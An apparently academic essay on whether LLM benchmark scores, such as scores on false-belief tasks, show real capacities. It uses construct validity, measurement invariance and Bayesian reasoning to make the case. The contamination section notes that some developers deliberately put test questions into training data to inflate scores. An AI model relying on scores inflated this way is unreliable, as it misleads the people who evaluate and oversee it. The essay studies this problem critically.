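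By Sober's reasoning, a model's silicon hardware removes a reason to expect the same mechanism as in people, but it is not evidence of a different one. The training data are a more serious problem because they make a particular rival explanation plausible. An LLM may well have read thousands of false-belief stories, which a six-year-old has not. Even so, unusual training does not show that the result is different. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, points out that a model could learn a language very differently from a child and still acquire the knowledge it needs to interpret the language correctly.

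The crow supports Grzankowski's argument less well than the child does. Most birds and mammals do not make tools, so crows and people almost certainly evolved the ability separately. By Sober's standard, common ancestry then gives us no particular reason to think they make tools in the same way, though we may be able to infer more general things from it about how their brains learn. If we are confident that a tool-making crow is doing something intelligent, much of our confidence must come from the experiments that vary the task. This suggests that good tests of behaviour can make up for much missing background knowledge.

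### The lifelong pen-pal

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, argues that it is arbitrary to ask more of a machine than of a person. In his example, you have exchanged letters with a pen-pal all your life and concluded, without meeting them, that they have a mind. Harnad says that neither their appearance nor any fact about biology would play a part in that judgement, so it would be arbitrary to change it just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, adds that brain researchers have no idea how our minds work either, so if we are convinced that computers work in the wrong way, it cannot be because we know the right way.

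Chen and colleagues make a similar point about LLMs, as do Bonard and Rapaport (2026) in *Has AI Succeeded?*. History supports this point. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, yet he could presumably tell which of his students could follow an argument.

People in Aristotle's time had no idea how anyone worked, but they knew that children are born to people and grow into adults who reason much as other adults do. That gave them a reason to think that other people worked as they did. We may not think about a pen-pal's biology, but most of us would assume that a human being was writing the letters. As Sober notes, one person's mental states can be a good guide to another's even if no one understands why. Similarly, psychologists today trust false-belief tasks with children while disagreeing about how adults pass them.

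When we trust a person's test score, we rely on a reason to think that they work much as other people do, not on knowing how they produce their answers. This counts against the strong mechanism requirement, which demands a kind of knowledge about machines that we have mostly lacked about ourselves. But it doesn't answer Grzankowski's complaint that a machine's score lacks a kind of support that a child's score has.

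Harnad's example is persuasive largely because the correspondence is so long. He requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person, to any judge, for a lifetime, and he dismisses talk of percentages in such tests as "numerology". He also doubts that letters are enough, because a machine that could only read and write could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter. He therefore prefers a test in which a robot has to do everything that people can do. He accepts that passing could not guarantee that the robot had a mind, but he thinks we have no better evidence about each other's minds.

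A stranger's first letter is much weaker evidence, since even ELIZA could impress people for a few exchanges. The longer and more varied the behaviour, the less we need to know beforehand about who or what produces it. Kosinski's forty stories are much closer to a first letter than to a lifelong correspondence. Someone could therefore agree with Harnad about pen-pals and still think an LLM's score on those stories needs more support than a child's.

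### People who pass in the wrong way

People's scores can mislead us as well. In the early 1970s, Stanley Erlwanger visited a class of American sixth-graders to help pupils who were having trouble with mathematics. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old in the class who did not seem to need help. Benny had used a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) since second grade. Pupils worked through it on their own and had to score at least 80% on each test before moving on. Benny was progressing faster than most of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

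Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and Benny wrote 1.2. His rule was to add the top and bottom of the fraction and then put in a decimal point. This rule gives 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and Benny accepted both answers. To add decimals, he added the digits as if they were whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the question and put the same number in his answer, so .3 + .4 became .07. Placing the point this way is correct for multiplication, and Benny correctly gave .024 for .2 × .3 × .4. A test on multiplying decimals might therefore have missed his errors with fractions and addition.

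*The case of the Case of Benny* (Leatham and Winiecke, 2014) explains how Benny passed. The answer key gave only one form of each answer, so a pupil who wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2 lost the mark. Benny knew that 2/4 and 1/2 were equal, and he came to believe that all his rejected answers were right answers in the wrong form. He then looked for patterns in the answers the key accepted and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase". Many exercises were also easy to fill in by following the example above the blank.

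Erlwanger discovered all this by talking to Benny. He asked him how he decided where to put the decimal point, and turned a fraction upside down to see whether his answer would change, without hinting at which answers were correct. Rapaport recalls Turing's remark that examiners use oral examinations in this way, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Test theorists call Benny's explanations evidence about response processes. They described how he got his answers only in terms of rules he could put into words, and Erlwanger did not need to know anything about his brain. An interview may reveal less about an LLM because, as Rapaport warns, its explanation of an answer may be a rationalisation produced afterwards.

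Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons and interviewed him again five weeks later. By then Benny could write 8/100 correctly as .08, but he still thought that .3 + .4 was .07, so he had not simply been guessing. Because he is only one pupil, we cannot learn from the study how often children pass like this. Leatham and Winiecke examined 311 references to the study and found that a quarter used it to argue that correct answers do not imply understanding.

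Coaching can also improve a person's performance on a task without giving them the broader ability we would normally infer from it. Psychologists have tried to teach theory of mind to autistic people, and Fletcher-Watson and colleagues analysed 22 randomised trials with 695 participants in Cochrane's *A review of evidence on the use of interventions* (2014). They found some evidence that people can learn theory of mind or the skills that lead up to it, such as recognising emotions or sharing attention. They found little evidence that people keep these skills or use them in other settings, such as when a child who has learned to share attention with a therapist meets an unfamiliar adult.

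The reviewers rated this evidence as low or very low in quality, so the training may carry over more than they could detect. *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?* reports that autistic young people responded more empathically in naturalistic situations after training, while a waiting-list group did not improve. But earlier studies had found no change in how parents rated their children's general social skills. If we learned that a child had spent a month practising false-belief stories with a tutor, we would be more cautious about her score on another such story and want to see how she handled something the tutor had not covered.

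When we trust a person's score, we assume that they reached their answers in roughly the usual way. This assumption is generally safe, partly because people cannot memorise very much, but we drop it when we hear about a tutor or a flawed answer key. An LLM has been trained on an enormous amount of text that may include the exam, which is a good reason to give its score less weight than a child's. But some people may also have seen the exam, and with them we ask more questions and find out how they learned. Anyone who thinks that no amount of questioning could do for a machine what it did for Benny needs a further argument, because that conclusion does not follow from the way we trust people.

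## What makes a score a measure of a capacity?

Benny's test scores partly measured how good he was at working out which answers would match the answer key, but his teacher took them as a measure of how well he understood mathematics. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its designers say it measures. A "construct" is something that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or anxiety. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what gives a test construct validity, including whether it depends on the process behind the answers.

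### Three accounts of validity

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the simplest account, which is that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature is real and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. On this account, a false-belief task is a valid test of theory of mind in LLMs only if theory of mind exists in LLMs and differences in it cause differences in their scores.

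The causal account comes closest to requiring knowledge of the mechanism, because calling a test valid in this sense is a claim about what produces its scores. It still requires less than the strong version does. The makers of early thermometers did not know what heat was, but they knew that it makes liquids expand, and that rough idea of the cause was enough. Behaviour can also provide evidence that an attribute exists. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 as something different from short-term memory. Experiments and analyses of people's test scores took about 25 years to show that the two are connected but distinct.

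When Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955, they argued that a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its expected relations to other abilities and to things we can observe. They called this web of relations a nomological network, and they did not require a causal explanation as well. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) illustrates this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. Scores on a reasoning test should therefore correlate with scores on other reasoning tests and, less strongly, with scores on working memory tests (convergent validity). They should correlate only weakly with scores on tests of unrelated things (discriminant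 validity). Millière and Buckner use similar evidence to explain why psychologists treat theory of mind as a distinct capacity. It appears early in childhood, concerns only agents, and can vary separately from general intelligence.

On the network account, it does not matter how a machine arrives at its scores as long as they fit the network.

Samuel Messick in 1989, and Michael Kane after him, asked whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. On this approach, someone who relies on a score has to set out the argument from the score to the conclusion and support each step. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts Messick's view of validity as a property of an interpretation with the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, who treat it as a property of a measuring instrument. Messick also takes into account the ethical consequences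 of using the score. How much the mechanism matters then depends on the conclusion. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that models with higher scores fill them in more accurately. A psychologist who concludes from the same score that the model reasons as people do needs evidence about how it reasons.

### Evidence about response processes

Professional guidance for test designers is closest to the views of Messick and Kane. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly, call for evidence to support each intended interpretation of a score, and describe five kinds. Designers can examine whether the questions cover the capacity, whether answers to different questions correlate as expected, how scores relate to other measures, and what happens when people use the test. They can also study response processes,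 meaning how test-takers reach their answers. For example, designers of a mathematical reasoning test should find out whether people are reasoning about the problems or following a routine that works only on those questions. They might ask people to explain their answers, as Erlwanger asked Benny, or record how long each question takes them.

A study of the computations inside an LLM would be evidence of this kind. The *Standards* do not require it for every test, partly because it could never be sufficient. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions the AIME, a mathematics competition that American students sit without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. AI researchers use its questions as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A model could use a good method on every question and still go wrong with larger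 numbers. We would learn that the test omits larger numbers by examining its questions rather than the model.

Borsboom and colleagues would give response processes a much bigger role. They write that validation research should focus on the processes through which an attribute affects the score, rather than on its relations to other attributes. So the dispute about LLMs is partly an old dispute about human tests. But even designers who take response processes very seriously interview only a sample of people while developing a test, and assume that other test-takers produce their answers in similar ways. Grzankowski finds too little support for that assumption in the case of LLMs.

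### One test, two groups

Suppose a school gives a mathematics test full of long word problems to native English speakers and to pupils who have just started learning English. Two pupils who are equally good at mathematics may get different scores because one of them struggles with the wording. The test is then measuring different things in the two groups. William Meredith gave the standard definition of what has gone wrong in 1993. Let $X$ be the score, $\theta$ the level of the capacity and $G$ the group. A test has measurement invariance if, for every score $x$, level $t$ and group $g$,

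$$P(X = x \mid \theta = t,\; G = g) \;=\; P(X = x \mid \theta = t).$$

If a test is invariant, then once we know how much of the capacity someone has, learning which group they belong to should not change the score we expect. The groups can still have very different averages. For example, a class that has had more teaching than another should do better.

A test can work for people but not for models. Suppose a false-belief quiz is given to 100 people, some of them very young children, and to 100 language models. Half of each group can reason about false beliefs, and 90% of those who can pass in both groups. Young children who lack the capacity usually say that a character will look for an object where it really is, so only 10% of them pass. Models that lack it have often picked up a shortcut, such as naming the first location in the story, and 80% of them pass.

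| | People who pass | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Have the capacity | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Lack the capacity | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Of the 50 people who pass, 45 (90%) have the capacity, compared with 45 of the 85 models that pass (53%). We would have said 50% before seeing any scores, so passing is almost no evidence that a model has the capacity. The difference arises because the probability of passing without the capacity is 0.1 for people and 0.8 for models.

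Invariance does not require the two groups to use the same process. An electronic calculator multiplies in binary and a schoolchild does not, but a page of sums could be an equally good test of both. The difficulty in practice is that nobody can observe $\theta$, so researchers have to look for signs of it in the pattern of answers. They often assume that the answer to question $i$ depends on the capacity in a straight line,

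$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a baseline, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and $\lambda_i$, the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the capacity. If the loadings differ between two groups, the test is not working in the same way in both.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality testing. To assess open-mindedness, one questionnaire asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The loading, which measures how strongly answers to this item are related to the trait, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation among people and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's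 answers.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 470 answers came from different people, while the 100 answers came from one model and differed only because of randomness in how it generates text. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in her answers would probably not reflect open-mindedness either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a single model as a population is disputable. The alternative is to compare many models, but that requires deciding what a representative sample of LLMs would be, and thousands of the available models are variations on a few originals.

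Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using tests designed for people on AI and develop new ones for it. They compare an LLM taking an intelligence test to a robot arm wearing a heart-rate monitor. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They also point out that a model can easily appear human on a personality test. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores for the main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample. Many questionnaires reverse the wording of some questions, so a model that gives the same answer to every question will also score near the middle.

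Sühr and colleagues are right that similar averages are very weak evidence. But the comparison with a heart-rate monitor has the same weakness as the mirror-test robot, because it persuades us by relying on what we already know about the inside of the machine. Designing new tests doesn't remove the problem either. If researchers call a new test a test of reasoning, readers will understand the word as they do when it is applied to people, and Sühr and colleagues say that such a claim needs strong correlations with indicators of the human trait. Their argument does establish that anyone who interprets a model's score as they would a person's has to give evidence that the test still works for models. Much of that evidence could come from behaviour.

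### Are correlations enough?

Freiesleben thinks the network account is the best one for LLMs. His main objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways we associate with reasoning. Defenders of the causal account could point to studies of models' internals, but he considers these too fragmentary so far to support claims about anything as broad as reasoning. They could also say that if the attribute does not exist, we should stop talking about models' capacities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. Identifying the capacity with the behaviour itself does not help the causal account either, since doing well on reasoning tasks does not cause a model to do well on theory-of-mind tasks.

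He has a different complaint about Messick and Kane, that they tell us to justify our conclusions but say little about what "reasoning" means. He notes that Kane himself thought conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Some of this shows only that the causal account is hard to apply. It may be difficult to find out whether a model has a general ability to reason that affects its scores, but that does not make it the wrong question. The causal account also does not require the ability to be located in one identifiable component.

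Borsboom had already raised two difficulties for networks. The first is that psychological theories are too vague to fix what their terms mean. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, he calls what psychologists have "nomological sketchwork". Freiesleben replies that researchers can build much richer networks for LLMs, because it is much easier to give hundreds of tests to one model than to one person. The second, more serious difficulty is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", as Borsboom and colleagues write in a line that Freiesleben quotes.

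Among primary school children, for example, bigger feet go with better reading, a larger vocabulary and better arithmetic, because all of these increase with age. Foot length would therefore have many of the correlations we expect of reading test scores, even though it doesn't measure reading ability. Freiesleben answers that if a capacity causes the scores, they will have the right correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary. If there is no such cause, he thinks a good fit still gives us some justification for describing models in psychological terms. The first part of his answer is correct, but in giving it he concedes that a test can fit the network and measure something else.

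For LLMs, the obvious counterpart of age is size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at how 4,395 models did on 19 kinds of question, which ranged from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. The standard statistical model for such data is

$$B = LF + E.$$

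$B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each task and a column for each LLM. $F$ contains each LLM's level on a few underlying factors, $L$ contains each task's loadings on those factors, and $E$ contains errors, such as those caused by one task's confusing instructions. Each score is therefore the sum of the LLM's factor levels, weighted by the task's loadings, plus an error. If several tasks measure the same capacity, they should all have high loadings on one factor, and tasks that measure something else should not.

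Kearns allowed for five factors. One accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together, and it had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. It also rose with the size of the LLM, although the analysis did not include size. Kearns concludes that this factor is a stand-in for size and that earlier researchers who found a similar one were wrong to call it a general ability. That may go too far. Reading ability also rises with age, but we do not say that reading tests measure age. A larger model might do better on everything because it has more real general ability, and we cannot tell from the correlations whether it does.

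Kearns then tried a model in which size affects the factors directly and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and multi-step reasoning. But the S-shaped curve produced almost the same three factors when Kearns left size out, so the split seems to come from the curve. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better on average than a rival method, though the difference was not statistically significant. The number of capacities we find in a set of scores can thus depend on the equation we fit to them, much as Borsboom's warning would lead us to expect.

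Correlations are more useful for exposing bad tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 48 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or simply because it is bad at reasoning.

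Human ability tests nearly all correlate with one another too, so broad agreement between benchmarks does not by itself discredit them, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. But psychologists can usually find that tests of the same ability agree more with one another than with tests of other abilities, and reasoning and knowledge benchmarks mostly lacked this pattern. Some benchmarks did diverge as they should, since models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests for wrongly refusing harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found these patterns in the benchmarks from scores alone, without examining the inside of any model.

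### What benchmark designers check

Few benchmark designers report evidence as thorough as this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 35% compared it with other benchmarks for similar things, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

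Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of how well models answer such questions, although models may have seen some of them in training. They are more doubtful about treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three. As Messick and Kane would expect, a score that is good evidence for a modest conclusion can be poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

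They also write that, for many of the things researchers want to measure, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Yet nearly all their recommendations concern the test. They tell designers to define the capacity, check whether models are failing only because of the answer format, choose questions that represent the whole range, keep some questions secret and study models' mistakes. Knowing a model's algorithm would not make up for failing to define the capacity. If the designers of a reasoning benchmark have not said what they mean by reasoning, we could know exactly how a model got its answers and still be unable to say whether it had reasoned.

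## How much does a score show when the process is unknown?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, lets us put a figure on how much a score shows. Let $C$ mean that a system has the capacity and $\neg C$ that it lacks it. After the system passes a test,

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg C \mid \text{pass})} \;=\; \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg C)}.$$

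When a system passes the test, we multiply our earlier odds that it has the capacity by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if the system has the capacity, divided by the probability of a pass if it lacks the capacity. Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 9 to 1 are 90%.

We can apply this to the imaginary false-belief quiz for people and language models, where we began at even odds and 90% of those with the capacity passed. Only 10% of young children without the capacity passed, so the likelihood ratio for a child is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a pass raises the probability that the child has the capacity from 0.50 to 0.90. If models without the capacity pass 80% of the time, perhaps because the questions were in their training data, the ratio for a model is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.53.

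A score is uninformative if the ratio is exactly 1, which happens when systems without the capacity pass just as often as systems with it. So the strong mechanism requirement implies that the ratio is 1 for every model whose process we do not know. But ignorance of the process does not make the ratio 1. If we are unsure how a model without the capacity would be getting its answers, we can average over the possibilities:

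$$P(\text{pass} \mid \neg C) \;=\; \sum_i P(\text{process}_i \mid \neg C)\, P(\text{pass} \mid \text{process}_i, \neg C).$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model saw the questions. Without the capacity, it would pass 80% of the time if it had seen them and 10% of the time if it had not, or 45% on average. With the capacity, it would pass 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and a pass raises the probability that the model has the capacity from 50% to 67%.

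We may have no basis for the 50%, or for any other figure. If we can say only that a model without the capacity would pass between 10% and 90% of the time, then the probability that a model that passes has the capacity is anywhere from 0.90 to 0.50. In that case we don't know how much the score shows. We could reasonably say this about many published scores, but it doesn't mean that they show nothing.

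### Contamination

Test questions get into training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) mentions blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, practice data that resemble the test, and benchmark files that developers collect along with the rest of the web. Some developers also include the questions on purpose to raise their scores.

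Developers can filter out exact copies of test questions, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and artificially generated text may still point to the right answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found "semantic duplicates" of questions from major reasoning benchmarks, meaning passages that set the same task in different words or supply the insight needed to solve it. Training a model on duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions could also improve its answers to the benchmark's other questions, though mostly not its scores on related benchmarks. Keeping half of a benchmark secret is therefore not enough, because a model trained on duplicates of the other half may do well on the secret half without having the general ability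 being tested.

Contamination is also hard to detect. When researchers hid a wrong option from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the originals. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method that works consistently. It concludes that we can rarely rule contamination out and that this weakens the inference from score to capability. This does weaken the inference, but how much depends on how likely contamination is. If the chance that our model saw the questions is 5% instead of 50%, we still have not ruled contamination out, but a pass raises the probability to 0.87, nearly as high as for the child.

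In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro distinguishes checking a particular test for contamination, which he considers essential, from dismissing every good score because the model might have seen something similar. He notes that we don't ask mathematicians to prove that they never met a similar problem as students, since working on similar problems is how people learn mathematics. This is a fair point, and it complicates how we weigh a score. A model that has read thousands of false-belief stories is more likely to pass even if it lacks the capacity being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence. But it may also be more likely to have acquired that capacity, which should raise the odds we give it before seeing the score.

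### When a failure outweighs many successes

Suppose we give the model a fresh variant of the test, different enough that a model without the capacity passes only 20% of the time, even if it passed the original. A model with the capacity still passes 90% of the time. After the first pass, the probability that the model has the capacity is 0.53. Passing the variant multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability to 0.84. Failing it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which lowers the probability to 0.12. A failure therefore changes our estimate much more than the original pass did.

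This is the logic behind Ullman's claim that outlying failures should count for more than success on average. In his multiplication example, a machine that has memorised the times tables and a machine that can multiply would both get the hundred easy questions right, so those answers hardly help us tell them apart. Asking for 213 × 261 does help, because the machine that memorised the tables will almost certainly get it wrong.

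We can multiply the odds by 1.125 for each of a hundred passes only if the passes are independent given whether the system has the capacity. On a contaminated test they are not, because a model that memorised the answer key will get every question right for the same reason. The chance that a model without the capacity passes all hundred may still be close to 80%, in which case the hundred passes together are little more evidence than one. Multiplying the ratios anyway would wrongly take us from even odds to about 130,000 to 1.

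A failure is weaker evidence against a capacity when the test makes an auxiliary demand, meaning that it also requires something outside the capacity, such as following a confusing instruction. Suppose the fresh variant makes a demand that causes half of the capable models to fail, while models without the capacity still fail 80% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that a model has the capacity by only 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the probability falls from 0.53 to 0.41.

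| Result | Chance if capable | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child passes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Model passes a test it may have seen | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| It then passes a fresh variant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| It fails the fresh variant instead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| It fails a variant with an auxiliary demand | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

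Ullman's multiplication example works because we assume that a machine with a general method would hardly ever fail on 213 × 261. Many people who know long multiplication would get it wrong if they did it in their heads. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) cites LLMs' trouble with large numbers as a case where researchers might wrongly conclude that an ability is missing. Animal researchers have made this mistake, for example when the design of their experiments hid dogs' ability to track objects that were out of sight. Repeating a test does not help if the same obstacle causes every failure, or if the model passes every time because it has memorised the answer key.

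We may also underestimate how often capable people fail. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to name the bias of judging animals against an exaggerated idea of how well people typically do. A researcher with this bias will assume that anyone with theory of mind passes tests of it nearly every time, and so will read too much into a model's failure.

### Finding the missing number

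Most disagreement about what a good score shows is over how likely a system without the capacity would have been to pass. Knowing what was in the training data can help us estimate this. If the data are public, researchers can search them for the test and close variants of it, but most companies keep their data secret.

New tests can make the number smaller. *Deflating Deflationism* calls questions written specially for a test the gold standard for ruling out contamination, but asks how new they have to be. Changing the characters' names in a false-belief story is presumably not enough, and nobody has said exactly what would be. New tests can also lose their value once models train on them. Ullman declined to publish a systematic way of generating altered stories because a model could then train on a huge number of them. It might see stories so similar to any new one that it could answer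 correctly without reasoning about anyone's mind. He apologises in a footnote for probably having contributed to this problem himself. In our example, publishing the variant could push the 20% back up towards 80%, and passing it would then show no more than passing the original.

Looking inside the model can also help us estimate how likely it is to pass without the capacity. If researchers found that a model had stored the answer key, we would know that it could pass without the capacity. If they found that it kept a separate record of what Sam had seen, they would have direct evidence for the capacity. Gilestro suggests using evidence about the mechanism to set the starting odds and behaviour to supply the likelihood ratio. But finding a stored answer key would mainly change the likelihood ratio, because a pass would then be weaker evidence for the capacity.

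We need a probability to apply Bayes' rule, but it does not matter how we get it. So knowing how a model produces its answers is one way to make its score informative, and it is necessary only if we cannot estimate that probability well enough another way.

### Where should we start?

Many researchers would not start at even odds, as we have so far. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model can reason about false beliefs. The pass on the contaminated test raises her estimate to 11%, and the pass on the fresh variant raises it to 36%, compared with 84% for someone who started at even odds. If the model then passes two more variants that are equally demanding, and different enough that no single trick would get it through them all, her estimate rises to 92% and the other person's to 99%. Good evidence can therefore overcome initial doubt, but when the evidence is a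 single score, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds.

No evidence can raise a starting probability of zero. Gilestro gives a historical example close to this. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston, wrote accomplished poetry, and eighteen prominent citizens examined her and attested that it was hers. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. He had decided beforehand what an African could be, so no poem could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people are not comparable with anything in the debate about LLMs. He thinks sceptics about LLMs should have to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

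Ullman thinks machines could in principle have any human mental ability, so his scepticism is not of this kind. He strongly presumes that models lack theory of mind, partly because people readily see minds in things, much as they see faces in clouds. This is a good reason to distrust the impression we get from chatting with a model. It is a weaker reason to start with low odds of theory of mind before a test that we mark against an answer key. How human the model seems doesn't affect the key, and our tendency to see minds doesn't show how many LLMs have theory of mind.

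Ullman also calls his presumption a "zero-hypothesis", which brings to mind the null hypothesis in statistics. Statisticians require researchers to reject the null hypothesis before concluding that something had an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that they can justify this special treatment by how they design experiments and calculate the variation expected by chance. Calling the hypothesis that an animal lacks an ability "the null" doesn't justify treating it the same way, so a sceptic has to give reasons for preferring it, like anyone else.

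Researchers who study animal behaviour have argued for over a century about whether to be sceptical by default. Most of the debate has been about Morgan's Canon, a rule the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. A dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch might understand latches, or it might have lifted this one by accident and learned to repeat the movement. Fitzpatrick shows in *Against Morgan's Canon* that researchers use the rule in several different ways. Some take it to mean that we should accept a lower explanation whenever one is available. Others only refuse to accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one.

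After our model passes the contaminated test, it makes much more sense to suspend judgement than to conclude, as the stricter rule requires, that it is using a shortcut. We have no evidence that it is, since the probability that it has the capacity is still slightly above one half. Even the milder rule goes wrong if researchers insist on showing that every lower explanation is impossible, because however many fresh variants a model had passed, they could always imagine some trick that would let it pass them.

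Fitzpatrick argues that both versions guard against only one of two mistakes. Researchers can also be too quick to deny an ability, as many were in the twentieth century, when they assumed that conditioning explained everything animals did. He proposes that we accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether they are higher or lower. Elliott Sober had already said, in a line Buckner quotes, that "the only prophylactic we need" against the biases that worried Morgan "is empiricism". In our terms, we should design tests with large likelihood ratios and accept whichever explanation the results favour.

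Someone still has to choose the starting odds, because empiricism alone does not provide them. Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge can justify low odds. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts. But he rejects a general bias that ignores the species.

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reconstruct Morgan's argument for his rule from two assumptions, though they do not set out to defend the rule. The first is that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and the second is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already explains everything the animal does, the higher one would have brought no advantage, so we have no reason to think it evolved. This argument does not assume that simpler explanations are more likely to be true,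 which Morgan denied.

Neither assumption applies easily to LLMs. A model that tracks beliefs need not also use a shortcut about popcorn bags. Training is a little like natural selection in that it tends to preserve whatever improves a model's predictions, but tracking what characters know would presumably help a model predict many novels and conversations. So the argument gives us no reason to start with low odds that a model tracks beliefs, even if a shortcut could explain its answers on one test.

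A more modest use of the canon suits LLMs better. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests applying it only where we know the simpler process is present. If we know that a species learns by association, we should rule out that explanation before we credit it with something more sophisticated. We know that LLMs memorise some of their training data. That evidence makes memorisation a serious rival explanation, regardless of how simple it is, so it is sensible to rule it out first.

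### Ascribing minds by default

Grzankowski had doubts about the tests of GPT-4, but he later defended a more generous default with Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that if a system shows knowledge, coherence and apparent interest over a long conversation, we may reasonably ascribe some mental states to it until we find a special reason not to, which the paper calls a "defeater". This default rests on extended conversation, like Harnad's judgement of his pen-pal, so it does not justify much confidence after one good test score. The paper then considers two kinds of objection that might defeat the default.

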